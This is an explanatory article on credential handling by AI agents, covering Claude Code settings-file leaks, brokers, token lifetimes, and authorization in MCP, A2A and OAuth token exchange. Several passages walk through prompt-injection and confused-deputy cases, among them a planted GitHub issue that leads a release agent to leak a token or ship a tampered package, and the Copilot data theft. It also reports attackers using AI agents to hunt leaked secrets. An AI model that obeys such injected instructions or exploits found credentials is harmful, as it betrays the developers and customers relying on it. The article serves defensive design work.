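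The defenders also point out that companies can change defaults. Claude Code could add its settings file to the project's `.gitignore`, or save a pattern instead of an exact command when it sees a password. Cherny said that Anthropic planned to prototype basic secret scanning, and advised developers to use the classifier-based auto mode instead of keeping lists of rules. A reader pointed out that auto mode could save the same commands, and Cherny agreed.

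The best evidence that defaults matter is the drop in leaks over 2026. GitGuardian counted 12,535 secrets leaked through Claude Code's settings files in April, the highest month, and 959 in October, a fall of 92%. It doesn't know what changed and says the question is for Anthropic. If Anthropic changed how Claude Code saves approvals, one company stopped most of these leaks without taking secrets away from anyone's agent. Publicity may also have helped, because Lakera published its findings in April. In October, about 31 secrets a day were still leaking, more than a year after users first reported the problem in August 2025.

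Better defaults would help less when an agent has a legitimate reason to read its secrets. The 352 skills that leaked credentials by printing them had permission to use those credentials. A new ignore rule would not have prevented any of these leaks, because the secrets went into the context window, not into a file that Git could skip.

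## Whether hidden or short-lived credentials still allow damage

If those skills had used a broker, their scripts would have had no credentials to print. If the credentials had lasted only an hour, the copies in the context window would soon have stopped working. Both measures protect against disclosure, in which someone learns a secret and uses it elsewhere. They do much less against misuse, in which someone tricks an agent into doing harm with access it is supposed to have.

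### A stolen token and a misled agent

A confused deputy is a program that someone has tricked into misusing its own access. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, and Kenney and colleagues think it describes exactly what goes wrong when an agent has broad access and takes instructions from untrusted sources. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no access to the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output there, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user didn't need a password because the compiler's permission was enough.

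Suppose the release agent writes release notes from the product's issues, which are problem reports that anyone can post on GitHub. An attacker posts an issue with a hidden instruction to copy the contents of `secrets.env` into the notes. If the agent does this, anyone who reads the notes can use the publishing token to publish packages in the developer's name. A broker prevents this because the agent has no token to copy.

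If the hidden instruction tells the agent to add a file to the package before publishing it, the agent adds the file and asks the broker to publish. The broker attaches the token because the request comes from the right agent and is going to the right address, and GitHub accepts the request. Every customer who installs the new version gets the attacker's file, although nobody has stolen the token. A short-lived token would not prevent this, because it would still be valid when the agent used it.

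Researchers have found both problems in widely used products. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside a project's automated jobs, could expose the jobs' secrets when the agent processed untrusted text from GitHub. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) also found that people can sometimes persuade agents to reveal the secrets they hold.

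Microsoft 365 Copilot had the confused deputy problem. According to Playtech's *Microsoft Copilot, transformat într-o armă de furt de date*, the security company Varonis showed that one click on a malicious link could make Copilot search the victim's emails and files on an attacker's behalf. The attacker didn't need the victim's password, because Copilot searched with the victim's permissions. The emails could include one-time login codes, so misusing an agent's access can also expose credentials. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

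### What the broker test measured

The most detailed public test of a broker covers only the disclosure of credentials. On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested the broker that their company, Corvic AI, sells. In the sandbox where customers' agents run code, they ran code that looked for credentials and tried to get the broker to send them to the wrong place. They ran two experiments, each with access to one outside service, with 16 probes in total. They wrote down the expected result of every probe before they started.

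The first experiment used FRED, a US economic data service. The code searched its environment variables, 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and the folders where systems place secrets for programs to read. It requested the credentials that Amazon's and Google's clouds give to programs on their machines. It also called FRED, two unrelated services and three echo services, which return a copy of each request they receive.

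The second experiment used GitHub. The code requested the account's details, looked for a credential in its own request and searched its environment variables for text that looked like a token. It then contacted two echo services and one unrelated service that requires a login.

A sandbox without a network connection would leak nothing and seem secure. To rule this out, the researchers included a positive control, a login to GitHub that had to succeed. They also included negative controls, which were requests that had to reach other destinations without the credential.

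All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub accepted the login, although the code had supplied no credential. Even while the GitHub connection was active, the echo services returned nothing that looked like a credential, and OpenAI's service replied that the login was missing. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables appeared to contain a secret. Neither cloud responded to the request for credentials within six seconds, so that route was closed, at least during the test.

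The call to FRED failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The researchers had decided to score whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure didn't count against the 16 probes. They treat it as a configuration mistake that exposed nothing, which is fair, but the failure weakens the first experiment. FRED's reply doesn't show whether the broker ever attached the key, and a key that the broker never attached can't turn up at an echo service. Only the GitHub experiment, with its two echo services and one unrelated service, therefore provides evidence that a working credential stays away from other destinations.

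Kenney and colleagues call their study small and don't claim that it certifies the product. They didn't test redirects, the capture of refresh tokens, or an approved service that an attacker has taken over. They searched for token formats, so they could have missed a key with no recognizable format, as the scanners of public code did.

None of the probes tested for misuse. Fixed code made all the requests, so no model had to resist a malicious instruction. The researchers say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection test against an agent that uses the broker.

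The researchers estimated the risks instead of running such a test. They rated the likelihood and impact of each of eight threats from 1 to 5, then multiplied the two ratings to get a score out of 25. These scores are their judgments about their own company's product, and they use them only to set priorities.

| Threat | Score without the broker | Score with the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
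| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| A credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| An attacker finds a credential where the agent's code runs | 20 | 4 |
| A connection allows more than the agent needs | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A secret leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Someone sets up a connection wrongly | 9 | 6 |

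The exact scores don't mean much, but their order is believable, partly because the researchers had a commercial reason to score their product well everywhere and didn't. The broker removes most of the risk from a pasted secret but very little from a connection with too much access. That connection's score fell only from 20 (a 4 and a 5) to 15 (a 3 and a 5), a one-point improvement in one of its two ratings. The researchers expect prompt injection to remain a substantial risk because it changes what the agent chooses to do, wherever the secret is.

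### How long a stolen token stays useful

The protection from a short lifetime is easier to calculate. Suppose a token lasts *T* minutes and a thief copies it at a random moment during that time. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*, and averages *T*/2. If the thief needs *u* minutes to do damage, and *u* is less than *T*, the chance that the token lasts long enough is (*T* − *u*)/*T*.

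At a random moment in its lifetime, a 10-minute token has 5 minutes left on average, and the chance that it has at least 5 minutes left is (10 − 5)/10, or 50%. A 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average, and the chance that it has at least 5 is 55/60, or about 92%.

Five minutes can be enough time for an attack. On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, the passwords with which programs identify themselves to a login server. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), written by GitGuardian, details one case in which an agent found a leaked secret and used it to log in to Microsoft's cloud as the application it belonged to. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was copying data from Azure Key Vault,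 where companies store keys and passwords. A batch of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but the agent corrected this without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute case was a single observation, not an average. Reports also differ on which software was used. Microsoft's post is mainly about ARTEX, an open-source tool that lets AI agents carry out attacks toward a goal the user sets, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed the five-minute case only to agent software in general.

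Other attacks took longer. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a case, described by Google, in which attackers went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a group that guessed passwords took just under three hours to get privileged access. The table applies the formula to all three times and includes a 24-hour token and the 30-day limit proposed for the release agent's tokens.

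| Token lifetime | Average time left | Chance of at least 5 minutes | Chance of at least 15 minutes | Chance of at least 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 92% | 75% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 99.7% | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| 30 days | 15 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The usual one-hour token therefore gives little protection against the fastest attacks, though it stops the slowest. The five minutes included the time the agent spent searching, so a thief who already has a token would need less time.

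However, the credential in Microsoft's case was a lasting secret that somebody had left in public code, where it worked until someone revoked it. A one-hour token in the same place would have worked only if the search had happened within an hour of the leak. Short lifetimes are therefore a very good defense against the leaks that researchers counted in public files, where a secret may sit for months or years before someone finds it. GitGuardian tested how quickly an ARTEX agent could find such secrets in a simulated code repository with nine planted credentials. The agent started looking within 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials, and it found eight of the nine whenever it investigated. The model refused to use them.

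A thief who is present while the agent works has better odds than the formula gives, because agents often get a token just before they use it. If the release agent gets a 10-minute token at 3:00 and reads the malicious issue at 3:01, the thief has nine minutes to use the token. Proof of possession would make the copied token useless, but the package registry doesn't support it.

The damage can also outlast the token, since a tampered package can stay in the registry after the token expires. A thief may also use a few minutes with the token to get lasting access, so an expiry date gives little protection if the token can create other credentials. Help Net Security advises firms that have replaced a leaked credential to look for new keys, accounts and permissions that the thief may have created.

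Shorter token lifetimes also make an agent more dependent on the login server. An agent that runs all day must renew 10-minute tokens at least 144 times, compared with 24 times for one-hour tokens, and it stops working if the login server is unavailable for more than a few minutes. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for a token that can change customer data, but shorter lifetimes would do nothing about the extra file in the package.

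### Narrow the scope

A credential's scope limits the damage that theft or misuse can do. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* describes a login that the UK Planning Inspectorate had left in public code for 18 months. The security company ControlPlane found that the login could read and change everything in the organization's Microsoft 365 system. The Inspectorate says that it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report and that no data breach occurred. The mistake would have been much less dangerous if the login had opened only the one set of documents it was meant for.

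A narrow scope requires someone to know in advance what the agent will need. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is difficult because the user gives the agent a goal and the agent chooses the steps as it learns more, so two ways of reaching the same goal may require different permissions. The agent needs enough access at the start to look around, but not so much that its later steps are unrestricted. Some research systems choose permissions to fit the agent's plan or the wording of the task, but if a model makes that choice, it can choose wrongly.

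The release agent's access is easy to restrict because it does the same job every week. This is much harder for a coding assistant that gets a different task every hour, and an owner who tires of its failed requests may give it access to everything. Services can also limit how narrowly an owner can restrict access. For example, GitHub's package registry accepts only classic tokens.

### Check each action outside the model

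Even a narrow credential would let the release agent publish a package with the attacker's file in it, because publishing that package is its job. To stop this, a program that the agent can't change has to examine each action and refuse the ones that break a rule. A broker that checks the address and type of a request is a simple version of this. Kenney and colleagues also recommend checking the contents, the amount of data and whether the user is entitled to the action.

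The most useful rule for the release agent would require the package to match one built separately from code that a person has reviewed. The program would then refuse to publish the version with the extra file, because it wouldn't match. Other rules could allow only one package name and one release a day. These rules don't depend on detecting the prompt injection, but they can't catch malicious code that the reviewer missed.

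Zhou and Zhang describe more general research systems. Progent checks the details of each tool call against a policy and requires approval before anyone loosens the policy. ToolFence checks where sensitive values came from, so it could block a report from being sent to an address the agent found on an untrusted page. Other systems check the sequence of actions, because two harmless steps, such as reading a private file and posting a public comment, can be harmful together.

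The main drawback is the work of writing the rules and keeping them up to date. A rule can refer only to what the checking program can observe, and someone has to translate the firm's intentions into it correctly. Strict rules also block legitimate work. If the release agent publishes a faulty version in the morning, a limit of one release a day delays the repair until the next day. The checks are useless if the agent can bypass them, for example by publishing with an unchecked shell command, so the owner also has to close the other routes. A network proxy requires the same work.

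### Ask a person

Some actions are hard to judge by rule and serious enough to justify asking a person. Kenney and colleagues list money transfers, deletion, publication outside the firm, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive requests, and the release agent's main task is among these.

Approval takes time and attention, and if a release runs at night, the developer has to approve it the evening before. Zhou and Zhang warn that the conditions under which someone approved a delayed action may no longer hold when it runs. If the developer approves "tonight's release" at six in the evening and the agent reads the malicious issue at three in the morning, the approval will cover the tampered package.

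The firm can avoid this by having the agent build the package and the developer approve it in the afternoon, leaving only the upload for the agent to do at night. The checking program identifies the approved package by its digital fingerprint and rejects any other. If each approval takes five minutes, approving weekly releases takes the developer a little over four hours a year.

Asking developers to approve every command would take far more of their time and probably protect less, since they may approve requests without reading them, as with Claude Code's saved commands. Several systems that Zhou and Zhang survey try to ask less often. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining cases to an assistant, which can consult the user. Prudentia gives the agent the rules while it plans, so it can choose steps that don't need approval. Other researchers try to predict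 the user's answer, but a wrong prediction can allow an action the user would have refused.

The person approving the release also has to be able to recognize the problem. A package can contain hundreds of files, and a developer who sees only the release notes and an "approve" button will probably not notice an added file. The approval request should list what has changed since the last version, and the checking program has to produce that list because the agent may have been misled.

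## What the agent protocols say about passing credentials

Once the developer approves a new version, the release agent asks the documentation agent to update the user manual, which requires write access to the manual's GitHub repository. The quickest way to provide that access is to paste a token into a message. The rules for the release agent's secrets file forbid this but can't prevent it.

### A token in a message

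Suppose the release agent still has its original classic token and pastes it into a message to the documentation agent. The token then spreads on the documentation agent's side as it once did on the release agent's, and the service that carries the message also has a copy. The developer could search one laptop for the earlier copies, but some of the new ones may be on other people's machines.

*Hacking Moltbook* describes the security company Wiz's review of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and send one another private messages. Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor. Such a key is safe to publish if the database limits what each visitor can read, but Moltbook's did not. Anyone with the key could read 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. Moltbook closed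 off the messages on 1 February 2026, about two hours after Wiz reported the fault.

Wiz doesn't report how many conversations contained keys, and the agents may not have decided to send them. Wiz writes in one place that the keys were "shared between agents" and in another that "users shared" them. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, roughly 88 each, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program or a person with a script. The case is good evidence that keys end up in agents' messages and that one platform's mistake can then expose accounts at unrelated companies, but it doesn't show how often agents share keys by themselves.

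Moltbook's database also held the login token of every registered agent, so an attacker could have sent messages as any of them. Impersonation is a risk in the handover too, so the release agent needs some way to know that a message asking for a GitHub token really comes from the documentation agent.

Two protocols offer better ways to pass credentials than pasting them. MCP connects an agent to its tools, and A2A (Agent2Agent) lets one agent give a task to another.

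### What MCP settles

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in a revision dated 28 July, adapts OAuth to the case of one agent and one tool server. The program that runs the agent, which MCP calls the client, gets access in four steps:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and tells the client where to find out which authorization server it trusts.
2. The client goes through the usual OAuth approval with that authorization server, and names the tool server it wants to use.
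3. The client sends the access token in the header of every request. MCP forbids putting it in the web address.
4. The tool server checks that the token is meant for that server, and refuses any other.

Tying each token to one tool server keeps a malicious server from using it elsewhere. If the release agent used a translation server, that server couldn't use the token it received to log in to the firm's GitHub server. This protection works only if the authorization server can tie a token to one tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a tool server to pass the client's token to the services behind it, so a tool server that calls GitHub has to get a separate token for GitHub.

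The July revision also tightened the checks on authorization servers. If a reply names the server that sent it, the client must compare that name with the name of the server it started with, so that an attacker who runs one authorization server can't collect tokens from another. Model Context Protocol (2026) also lists a change that bars a client from reusing its own login details with a different authorization server.

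An agent can ask for more access partway through a job. If its token doesn't cover a request, the tool server refuses the request and lists the scopes it requires, and the client asks the authorization server for a new token. Under MCP, the client should request the new scopes together with the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. Access therefore tends to build up, and an agent that needed write access for one file may still have it hours later.

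All of these rules are optional, and they cover only servers that the client reaches over HTTP. A tool server that runs as a local program beside the agent should instead take its credentials from its environment, so the developer still relies on the environment variables and configuration files from which so many keys have leaked.

MCP's core rules also give an agent no way to pass part of its access to another agent under the second agent's name. The tool server checks which server a token is for but not which agent is presenting it, because the tokens are bearer tokens. If the release agent pastes its MCP token into a message, the documentation agent can use it at the same tool server, which will treat the documentation agent's requests as the release agent's.

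Long-running tasks may be another weak point. A proposal for MCP required servers to check, on every request about a task, that the client has permission to access it. Mindgard, a security company, points out that the sentence stating this requirement is missing from the specification published in July.

### How A2A starts a task

A2A covers how one agent asks another to do work, which MCP leaves out. More than 150 organizations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Version 1.0.0 came out in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a guide from a project that builds identity software for agents.

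The release agent first fetches the documentation agent's card, a file that the documentation agent publishes at a standard address on its site. The card gives the agent's name, address and skills, and lists the ways to log in. A2A allows five kinds of login: API keys, ordinary web logins such as a password or bearer token, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) and mutual TLS. An agent can also set separate login requirements for each skill.

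The card contains no credentials, so the release agent has to get one outside the protocol, such as by logging in to the firm's authorization server. It then sends the credential in the header of every request, and the documentation agent must check it every time.

A false card could make the release agent send its credential to a thief. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack called shadowing, in which a card copies one that the client trusts and changes only the address. An agent can sign its card so that others can detect the change, but signing is optional. Ghumare also points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the organization behind it should be given the work.

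With the card checked, the release agent sends the task. The messages below are shortened to the fields that matter here.

```http
POST /message:send
Host: docs-agent.firm.example
Authorization: Bearer docs-agent-token
A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Update the user manual for version 4.2." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The token in the header only gives the release agent access to the documentation agent's service. The documentation agent can't use it to change the manual on GitHub, so the handover also involves a credential for the repository. A2A treats this second credential quite differently.

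### How a task pauses for permission

The documentation agent writes its corrections and finds that it can't save them, because it has no access to the manual's repository. A2A has a task state for this situation, so the documentation agent pauses and replies:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-manual-42",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "parts": [
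          { "text": "I need write access to the manual's repository." }
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Software can recognize the state by its name, but a person or a model has to interpret the explanation, which is free text. The release agent can dispute, correct or reject the request by sending another message to the same task. It can also ask a person, another agent or a service to handle the request, or supply the access itself.

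If the release agent is itself working on an A2A task for someone else, it can also pause that task and pass the request up. Suppose the documentation agent gives work to a translation agent that needs access of its own. The translation agent pauses and passes the request to the documentation agent, which does the same, as does the release agent, until the request reaches the developer. If this happens at three in the morning, the whole chain waits for the developer to respond, which is still better than a model handing over a token on its own.

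A2A requires the requesting agent to arrange for the credential to arrive "out of band", meaning outside the A2A messages, unless the two sides have agreed on another way. For example, the documentation agent could send the developer to an approval page at GitHub. GitHub could then issue a token directly to the documentation agent, so the release agent would never have a copy.

The documentation agent may continue as soon as it has the token, without waiting for word from the release agent. The release agent therefore has to keep a connection open, register an address for notifications or check back from time to time. Eventually it finds this:

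```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-manual-42",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [
      {
        "name": "Change summary",
        "parts": [{ "text": "Corrected four pages." }]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A2A lets some minor credentials travel inside its messages. When a client registers an address for notifications, the request body includes a token that the other agent will use to log in there. Ghumare advises using a different token for each registration. In one of A2A's own examples, an agent returns a finished image as a link with a token in the web address, a place where MCP doesn't allow access tokens. Each of these tokens probably gives access to very little, but any log or transcript of the messages will include them.

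### What the permission means

The messages in the completed task contain no record of what the developer allowed. According to section 7.6.4 of the working draft of A2A, as AGNTCY quotes it, the protocol "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of any decision or credential the agent obtains. The agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension to A2A has to define them.

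For the documentation agent, that leaves these choices:

| Open choice | What somebody has to decide for the manual |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether "write access" means four pages, the whole manual or every repository the developer can reach |
| Representation | Whether the permission is a GitHub token, some other signed document or the word "yes" in a message |
| Validity | Whether it ends with the task, after an hour or only when someone cancels it |
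| Reuse | Whether it covers a later request on the same task, such as "fix the installation guide too" |
| Revocation | Who can cancel it, and how the documentation agent finds out |
| Onward sharing | Whether the documentation agent may give the translation agent the same access |
| Checking | Which program compares the actual changes with what the developer approved |

The draft addresses a little of this by barring an agent from treating the pause itself as permission to act. The agent also must not assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension allows it. This is a sensible default, because a prompt injection could otherwise turn an approval to correct a page into permission to delete one.

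GitHub issues the token in the handover, so GitHub's settings determine most of the entries in the table. The token has the permissions and expiry date that GitHub gave it, and GitHub has no record of `task-manual-42`. When the task ends, the token keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it.

The separate channel doesn't narrow the access either. A2A allows the release agent to fulfill the request itself, so it could send its classic token straight to the documentation agent over an encrypted connection. The transfer would follow A2A's advice and no other agent would see the token, but the documentation agent could still write to every repository the developer can reach.

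A2A requests are harder to check from outside than MCP requests. AGNTCY explains that an MCP request names the tool the agent wants to use, so a checking program can look that name up in its rules. An A2A request doesn't name a skill or operation. The receiving agent's card lists its skills, but the request is free text, and the agent works out what it means. A checking program between the release agent and the documentation agent would receive "Update the user manual for version 4.2" and would have to infer which permissions that involves.

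A2A is stricter about who may look at a task, requiring a permission check on every operation. Ghumare adds that knowing a task's ID shouldn't be enough to read it. These checks protect the task's contents, which matters most when they include a credential.

### Inside the message or around it

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting companies' systems, built a product that does put a credential there. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a rule for its gateway, a program that requests pass through on their way to an agent. If the firm put the documentation agent behind this gateway, the gateway would assume that every request, apart from requests for the card, needs a second token. It would look for that token in a particular field in the body of the message:

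```json
{
  "parts": [
    {
      "data": {
        "auth_credentials": { "accessToken": "github-token" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

If the field is missing, the gateway replies that the task requires authorization and lists the addresses of the login server and the scopes to request. The release agent gets a token from the login server and sends a new message with the token in that field. The gateway then moves the token into the authorization header, deletes it from the body and forwards the request. The documentation agent's model never receives the token, which is an advantage over pasting. But the release agent handles the token, and any program between the release agent and the gateway could record it.

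MuleSoft's gateway can keep the token and reuse it for the same user's later requests until it expires, so the developer doesn't have to log in for each task. The A2A draft permits this because it leaves token reuse up to each implementation.

However, the gateway identifies the user from the token in the request's original header. If the release agent logged in under its own name while working for several developers, the gateway would treat them all as one user. A token that one developer supplied could then be used for another's request. The firm would have to make sure the header identifies the developer.

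MuleSoft's design resembles A2A's earlier advice. In version 0.2.1 of A2A, the client was supposed to get the extra credential elsewhere and then supply it in a later message. In version 1.0, the credential normally goes through the separate channel. MuleSoft last updated its policy in June 2026, three months after version 1.0.0 came out, but the policy still supports version 0.3.0.

A firm can't avoid these differences by choosing one software library for its own agents, because the agent at the other end may use another:

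- MuleSoft's gateway puts the login details in the content of its reply. A library for the programming language Rust, Docs.rs' *a2a-rust 0.1.0*, defines its own set of fields for them and treats them as metadata, a separate part of the task. A client that looks only in one place would miss details in the other.
- AG2, a framework for building agents, reports the pause as an error that ends the task, and tells the developer to apply the credential and retry. Under A2A, the documentation agent may already have received its token and resumed. A retry that starts a new task could therefore have the documentation agent edit the manual twice.

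### Why the message body is riskier

The receiving agent's ordinary software can check a request's header and discard it before the model starts work. The software normally gives the body to the model because the body holds the task. A token in the body can therefore spread just as the developer's first paste did.

An A2A task can also include a history of its messages, which a client with access can request. The standard software stores tasks in memory by default. Ghumare recommends a database so that tasks survive a restart, which matters when a task waits until morning for the developer's approval. But the database then also stores any token in the messages, and its backups may keep the token after the task ends. Moltbook's messages leaked from this kind of database.

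Tokens can also end up in logs. A developer can set a logging program to leave out the authorization header because it has a standard name and place. That setting would miss a token in the message body, which may be in a field that only one company uses or in the middle of a sentence.

If the developer's token for the translation agent is passed back down the chain in A2A messages, the release agent and the documentation agent each receive a copy. A2A recommends, but doesn't require, that agents exchanging credentials this way tie each credential to the agent that asked for it, so that no one else in the chain can use it, and encrypt it so that no one else can read it. GitHub's personal access tokens can't be tied to one agent because they are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

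| Route | Who handles the credential | Where copies may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Body of an A2A message | Every agent the message passes through, and often its model | Task histories, databases, transcripts and logs |
| Authorization header | The software of the agent that receives the request | Logs and caches that record headers |
| Separate channel to the agent that asked | That agent's software | That agent's own storage |

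None of these routes removes the need to store the credential safely. MCP warns that attackers can steal tokens from a client's storage or from a server's caches and logs. The header route leaves tokens in these places too. The documentation agent must store its GitHub token while it works, so the choice between a file and a broker applies to it as well.

### Why the designers left it open

AGNTCY calls the gap in A2A deliberate. From early on, A2A's designers wanted to reuse established standards, and they treat agents as ordinary business applications that log in with the methods companies already use. They also designed A2A for agents that don't reveal their plans, memory or tools to one another. A2A therefore leaves each agent's owner to decide what each caller may do.

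Descope, which sells login software, says the protocol doesn't require a single authentication method because that would have kept many companies from adopting it. Some agents need only a simple API key, while others need OAuth or mutual TLS.

This reasoning is convincing for logging in, because the release agent can read the documentation agent's card, pick a method both support and use existing software. It is less convincing for the permission that comes back after a pause. The agents can't inspect one another, so they share only the card and the messages, and neither has a standard way to state that the access covers four pages until tonight. Each pair of companies has to agree on this separately or accept whatever the token allows. One proposal to fill the gap is A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension*, which lets an agent request signed proofs from the client during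 a task.

A2A alone couldn't make credentials expire with their tasks, though. Even if it required this, and a compliant documentation agent deleted its GitHub token when it finished the manual, a thief with a copy could still use the token, because GitHub decides when its tokens expire and doesn't follow A2A's rules. The limit would have to be in the token itself, in a form that GitHub checks.

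## Whether to combine existing standards or write new ones

A token can carry limits on its own use if the service that receives it checks them, and OAuth has had a method for issuing such tokens since 2020. Engineers disagree about whether this method, combined with a few others, is enough when agents pass work down a chain. Some think the combination needs only minor additions, while others think OAuth is the wrong starting point for agents and are writing new protocols.

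### A token made for one handover

GitHub doesn't accept tokens from another company's login server, so suppose the firm puts a broker in front of the manual's GitHub repository. The broker holds the GitHub credential and carries out only requests that come with a valid token from the firm's own authorization server. The developer has allowed the release agent to change the product's code, publish its packages and edit its manual. The agent gets a one-hour token each time it prepares a release.

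Delegation is one party giving another limited authority to act for it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next step of a job. Their standard is also known by its number, RFC 8693. At three in the morning, the handover would go like this:

1. The release agent asks the authorization server to exchange its token for one that works only at the documentation agent and covers only the manual. It sends the new token in the header of its A2A request.
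2. The documentation agent accepts the task but can't use that token on the repository. It asks the server for another exchange, this time for a token that the broker accepts.
3. The server checks what it has received against its own policy and issues the token.
4. The documentation agent sends the token to the broker with its corrected pages.

The request in step 2 has four fields that matter here, of which only `subject_token` is compulsory.

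| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | The token from the release agent | Identifies the developer as the person the work is for |
| `actor_token` | The documentation agent's own identity token | Identifies the agent that will use the new token |
| `resource` | The broker's address | Limits where the new token works |
| `scope` | `manual:write` | Limits what the new token allows |

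Once decoded, the token that comes back looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://manual.firm.example",
  "sub": "developer",
  "scope": "manual:write",
  "exp": 1796181000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/docs-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/release-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The `sub` field (for subject) names the developer, whose authority the agents are using. The `act` field (for actor) names the documentation agent, and the entry nested inside it names the release agent, which handed over the work. If another agent joins, the server nests the existing `act` entries inside a new one for that agent. Under IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft on how to read this record, a service normally bases its decision on both the developer and the outermost agent.

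The `aud` (audience) field limits the token to the broker. The `exp` field, a count of seconds, sets the token to expire at 3:10 a.m. UTC on 2 December 2026. The broker's log can show that the documentation agent changed the manual for the developer at the release agent's request. With the pasted classic token, GitHub would have recorded only the developer's name.

Jones and colleagues also allow impersonation, in which the new token names only the developer, so the broker can't tell that an agent is calling. The server's owner chooses between the two, so a firm that switches on token exchange doesn't automatically get a record of who acted for whom.

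### Who makes sure the authority narrows

Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow the authority passed on but never widen it. The token above follows this rule because it covers the manual but not the code or the packages. However, Jones and colleagues define how to request a token, not what it must contain, so the narrowing depends on the firm's server policy.

An agent can also ask for too much access by accident. If a request names several services and several scopes, the server treats it as a request for every scope at every service. If the documentation agent wants to read the code and write to the manual, it has to make two requests, because a single request would also ask for permission to write to the code.

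The rule also means that the release agent, which never edits the manual, has permission to do so only so that it can pass that permission on. If the server checks each new token against the previous one, the agent at the top of the chain needs every permission that any later agent will use, which makes it the best target for a prompt injection. At a July 2026 IETF session in Vienna on whether to start a group for agent protocols, Justin Richer remarked that attenuation is often an expansion of rights within a limited scope (draft minutes, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026). The server could instead check each token against what the developer has allowed, so that the documentation agent gets a permission the release agent never had. Token exchange allows either check, and the broker can't tell from the token which one the server used.

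Cancelling access is harder than granting it. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The main limit on leftover access is therefore the new token's short lifetime. If the developer cancels the release agent's access at 3:02, the documentation agent's token keeps working until it expires at 3:10, unless the firm has built its own way to pass on the cancellation.

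The server also has to make each agent log in before exchanging a token. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

### What a longer chain does to the record

Suppose the documentation agent passes its pages to a translation agent at another company, which has a terminology agent check the legal terms. If every server on the way kept the whole record, the last token would contain this:

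```json
{
  "sub": "developer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "terminology-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "translation-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "docs-agent",
        "act": { "sub": "release-agent" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Servers that exchange tokens don't have to keep a full record of the agents a request has passed through. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that every exchange in such a chain can be valid even though the chain itself has no standard form. The existing standard lets a server nest earlier agents in the record, but it has no common rules for extending the record, deciding how much of it to show, or checking it. One server may keep every agent's name and another only the latest. If one agent makes two exchanges in a row, its name can appear twice, and the server's programmers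 have to guess whether to merge the entries. So a firm can't rely on a rule such as "refuse changes that passed through an outside company" unless it knows how every server in the chain behaves.

The record can also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes an attacker who recombines steps from two or more genuine tokens into a chain that never happened. If one token shows the release agent handing work to the documentation agent, and another shows a test agent handing work to the translation agent, the spliced chain could show the release agent handing work to the translation agent. The nested entries are plain text without signatures of their own. A server signs the finished token, so nobody can edit it afterwards, but the signature doesn't help if the server accepted a false record.

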